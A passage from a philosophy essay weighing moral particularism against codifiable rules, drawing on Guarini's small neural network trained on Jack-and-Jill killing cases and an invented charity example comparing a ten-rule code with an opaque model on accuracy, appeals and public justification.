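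In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, the philosopher Marcello Guarini calls a standard of limited length and complexity "surveyable". A person can use a surveyable list of conditions as a premise when deciding what to do. A longer principle might be true but useless for that purpose.

If a network predicts verdicts better than short rules do, the network is itself a finite procedure for producing the verdicts it gets right. Its advantage is therefore evidence that the code is long or that nobody has found the short one yet, but it isn't evidence that there is no code. Evidence against even a thin code would have to come from verdicts that careful judges reliably agree on but networks fail to predict, however many examples they learn from. That evidence would still be inconclusive, because a better network might predict those verdicts later.

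Existing networks don't refute McDowell either. He thinks any code will eventually give a wrong answer, and every network so far has. Only a network that matched a wise person in every case would be a counterexample, and nobody could check every case.

### Does knowing right from wrong require a pattern?

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), first published in 2000, the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith start from the way new facts change our verdicts. We think an act is wrong because it broke a promise, then change our minds when we learn that it saved a life. We change them back when we learn that it cost many more lives. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument that this ability requires a pattern:

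1. People learn a word like "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to acts they have never met before.
3. The best explanation is that wrong acts have something in common, which people pick up from the examples.
4. So there is a pattern in the natural features of wrong acts, though it may be enormously complex.

The pattern doesn't have to be a single shared feature. Wittgenstein thought games have nothing in common except overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that every game could still have at least one feature from some list, such as a contest, a ball or a pretence. The list can't just name all the games, because "chess or tennis or poker" wouldn't help anyone recognise a new one.

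They also argue that if wrong acts had no natural property in common, it would be incredible that we use the word "wrong" so consistently. In moral arguments, we expect people to justify treating similar things differently. Someone who opposes contraception because it is unnatural has to explain why they don't oppose wearing glasses.

Tsu defends the particularists with several replies. One, from Jay Garfield, is that people could learn the pattern only if it were short and clear, in which case someone should have stated it by now. Neural networks weaken this reply, since they have learned from examples many patterns that nobody can state.

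Other replies offer different accounts of how people learn concepts. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones. John Horty thinks that people learn defaults, such as that birds fly, and also learn when to set them aside. Both accounts are plausible, and neither requires a feature that all birds share, but both are compatible with a finite code. For example, ProtoPNet compares photographs with stored examples and adds up the scores, and Horty's default about birds can be written as the rule list "if it is a penguin, it doesn't fly; otherwise, if it is a bird, it does."

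Tsu also points out that "jade" names two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. He considers "jadeite or nephrite" too trivial to count as a shared pattern, just as "stealing or killing" is too trivial to count as something stealing and killing share. "Jadeite or nephrite" is a poor explanation of why people group the two minerals together, but a jeweller could still use it as a rule. Whether a similar list would work for "wrong" depends on whether the list is finite and, if so, how long it is.

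One reply, based on McDowell's view, is that wrong acts may be united by our shared way of responding to them. Tsu imagines an elderly man who dances in colourful clothes for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would see filial piety, while an outsider could watch the dance many times without understanding why. If this is right, nobody could write the code by studying acts alone. But a network trained on people's verdicts learns their responses, so it could still be a code in the thin sense.

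The argument from competence therefore gives some reason to expect a thin code, but hardly any reason to expect a short one. People can also behave in an orderly way without being able to state any rules. The essay *Rules* gives the example of lions, which hunt together and share the kill without language.

### Jack, Jill and a small neural network

Dancy answered Jackson, Pettit and Smith by suggesting that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without principles. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, examined this idea with a small network. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and most cases include motives or consequences. For example, the training labels mark it as impermissible for Jill to kill Jack for money, but permissible for her to kill him in self-defence when this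 also saves many innocent people.

The network receives a case one phrase at a time. Its 24 hidden units combine each phrase with a copy of their own previous values, so they build up a representation of the whole case. A final unit then outputs the verdict. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Training worked much better when it also included verdicts on partial cases, such as "Jill kills Jack" followed by only the first of several motives.

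Some of the cases were based on a thought experiment by Judith Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Guarini labeled letting someone die to escape such a burden as permissible, but killing someone to escape it as impermissible. The network was trained on four examples of each kind and gave the intended verdict on all 33 test cases of each kind.

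To find out whether the network had learned anything like a principle, Guarini tested the factors separately. When the input was only that Jack killed Jill, the output was "impermissible". When Guarini replaced the act with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the output was "permissible". So killing seemed to count against an act, and escaping a burden in its favour. Each factor also tended to move cases in a consistent direction in the values of the hidden units.

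A less expected result came from a case in which Jill killed Jack to escape a burden that would have kept her in bed for nine months. The network classified this as impermissible, but the values of its hidden units were closer to those for the permissible cases. Guarini explains this by saying that escaping the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden units, and the final unit then reverses the balance. Something similar might happen when a person condemns an act but feels drawn to an analogy with one they accept.

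Guarini concludes that the network had learned contributory standards, which are principles like Ross's duties that count for or against an act without settling the verdict. This undermines Dancy's suggestion only somewhat, since Guarini chose both the phrases and the labels, and the network may have learned standards because the labels followed them. If the labels had included many of Dancy's reversals, it might have learned those instead. The network also has roughly 800 weights for only 326 training and test cases, so as a code for those cases it is longer than a list of the answers.

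Guarini also notes that the network can't give reasons to anyone. Another process would have to extract the standards from it and put them into words, and might get them wrong.

### Guiding a person, justifying a decision and checking a machine

A code that guides a person needs to improve on that person's unaided judgement, but it doesn't need to be as good as a network. People often interpret their duties in their own favour without noticing. McKeever and Ridge suggest that adopting a principle in advance can help. Someone who has resolved to repay friends before buying anything for herself will find it harder to treat this month as an exception. Dancy thinks the remedy is to look harder at the case, and he calls principles "at best crutches" in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Another particularist, David McNaughton, warns that relying on principles makes people inflexible.

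Research in other fields suggests that rules often do better than expert judgement, as Goldberg's models did. When Boerstler and colleagues asked people to make the same hard choices between kidney patients repeatedly, people gave their usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. If one of them followed a code that matched her usual answers 90% of the time, she would give those answers more consistently, even if a network could reach 95%. If she can also tell when the code is wrong, a less accurate code can still help.

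Justifying a decision is more demanding in one way, because a patient who doesn't get a kidney is entitled to know the actual reason. If a hospital uses a network to decide and then cites a rule fitted to the network's outputs as the reason, some patients will be given a rule that would have led to the opposite decision. The hospital can avoid this by using the rule to decide, even if the rule matches careful judges a little less often than the network does. But if the patients who lose out under the rule all belonged to the same group, they would have good grounds for complaint.

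Stephen Darwall argues that people can hold each other accountable only if they can state their principles publicly. Particularists reply that a hospital could instead discuss the reasons that apply to a particular patient. That may work well for a doctor with one patient, but it is harder for a hospital that must show thousands of patients it treated them alike.

A code for checking a machine can leave out most cases, but it has to be reliable on the cases it covers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine makes 10,000 decisions a day and staff review every decision that conflicts with the code. A code that covers everything and is wrong 6% of the time could raise nearly 600 false alarms a day, and the staff would soon stop paying attention. Three rules about the gravest acts might apply to only 100 of the decisions, and if they were wrong about two of those, they would raise at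 most two false alarms. Such a code couldn't replace the machine, but one rule against genocide would be enough to catch a network that labels genocide acceptable when the genocide creates jobs.

### Ten rules at 94% against a black box at 97%

Suppose a charity gives emergency grants to people who can't pay their rent. It has 1,000 past applications, and a panel of careful judges has decided who should have received a grant. A ten-rule code matches the panel's decisions on 94% of the applications, and an opaque model matches them on 97%. Wrongly refusing someone may lead to an eviction, so the charity counts it as ten times as bad as wrongly paying someone. All these figures are invented.

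| | Ten-rule code | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong grants | 40 | 15 |
| Total cost | 240 | 165 |
| Wrong refusals left after appeals | 8 | 12 |
| Total cost after appeals | 120 | 135 |

The code makes twice as many errors as the opaque model, but their total cost is only about one and a half times as high because most of them are wrong grants. The opaque model is still clearly better before any appeals.

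The comparison changes if people can appeal. An applicant who knows which rule led to her refusal can point out that the charity recorded her income wrongly, or that the rule ignores something important. An applicant refused by the opaque model doesn't know what to dispute. In the table, appeals correct 12 of the code's 20 wrong refusals but only 3 of the model's 15, which makes the code slightly better overall. If appeals corrected only 10 of the code's wrong refusals, the model would still be ahead. The case for the code therefore depends on a working appeals process, and the comparison should also include the staff time appeals take.

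The charity could also make either system more generous, which would reduce wrong refusals but increase wrong grants. It should choose the best setting for each system before comparing the two.

The error counts so far are correct only if the panel was right. Suppose that 25 of the code's 40 "wrong" grants went to former prisoners whom the panel had rejected only because of their records. The opaque model learned to reject them too, which accounts for part of its three-point lead over the code. If the charity decides on reflection that the panel was unfair, the code's errors fall from 60 to 35 and the model's rise from 30 to 55. The code's accuracy is then 96.5% and the model's is 94.5%.

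### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Rudin proposes banning black boxes where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, which would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the black box. In one respect, the case for this is stronger in ethics than in lending. A bank can show that its black box predicts repayment more accurately, whereas a company selling a moral black box can show only that it agrees more often with certain people, and some of that extra agreement may be worthless or harmful. Rudin also complains that companies profit from opaque models while other people suffer for the mistakes, and this complaint would apply equally to a company selling moral verdicts.

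The comparison with human judgement weakens the argument. Banks have long used scorecards, but the usual alternative to a moral code is a person, who often can't fully explain her judgement either. It would be absurd to require someone to write down her rules before leaving a party to comfort a friend. But her friends can question, persuade and blame her, and she decides for only a few people. The burden of proof makes more sense for institutions and machines with power over many strangers.

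The ban would also rarely apply at present. Interpretable models have matched black boxes on moral choices about pedestrians and kidney patients, but only after researchers reduced each case to a few features. Nobody has shown a match for stories in ordinary words. Rudin's weaker proposal, which requires organisations to report how well interpretable models do, would be useful even where those models are less accurate. An organisation could publish its best short set of rules along with a sample of cases where the black box gives a different verdict. Other people could then judge whether those verdicts reflect something important or only a copied prejudice.

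None of this settles who bears the burden of proof in the philosophical debate. A particularist who thinks no code captures everything that matters could still want a charity to publish its rules so that applicants know what to expect. Brad Hooker considers this predictability one of the main advantages of principles. Dancy replies that people can predict each other's behaviour without principles, but this is more plausible among friends than between an applicant and a charity.

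The best reason to accept some loss of accuracy is that people can correct a public rule for everyone at once. If an applicant shows that a rule requiring six months at the same address excludes people who have fled violent homes, the charity can add an exception that covers every later applicant in that position. When a black box makes the same mistake, finding out who else was affected is much harder.

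The main objection is that the code wrongs more people in the meantime. In the charity example, the code initially makes five more wrong refusals per thousand applications, and those people didn't agree to be refused so that everyone else could have the right to see the rules. They are also likely to be people in unusual circumstances, since short rules usually fit common cases best. Publishing the rules may also tell dishonest applicants what to claim. Rudin replies that in a well-designed system, people get a better score by actually improving, for example by paying off debts, but that doesn't help with claims the charity can't check.

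Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends a lot on whether the charity can correct its mistakes. It can still pay a grant after a successful appeal, if the appeal is quick enough to prevent an eviction. An ambulance service that sends its only crew to the wrong patient can't undo that. The extra three points of accuracy would matter more for the ambulance service, if they reflect better decisions, and a short code might be more useful for checking the black box than for replacing it.
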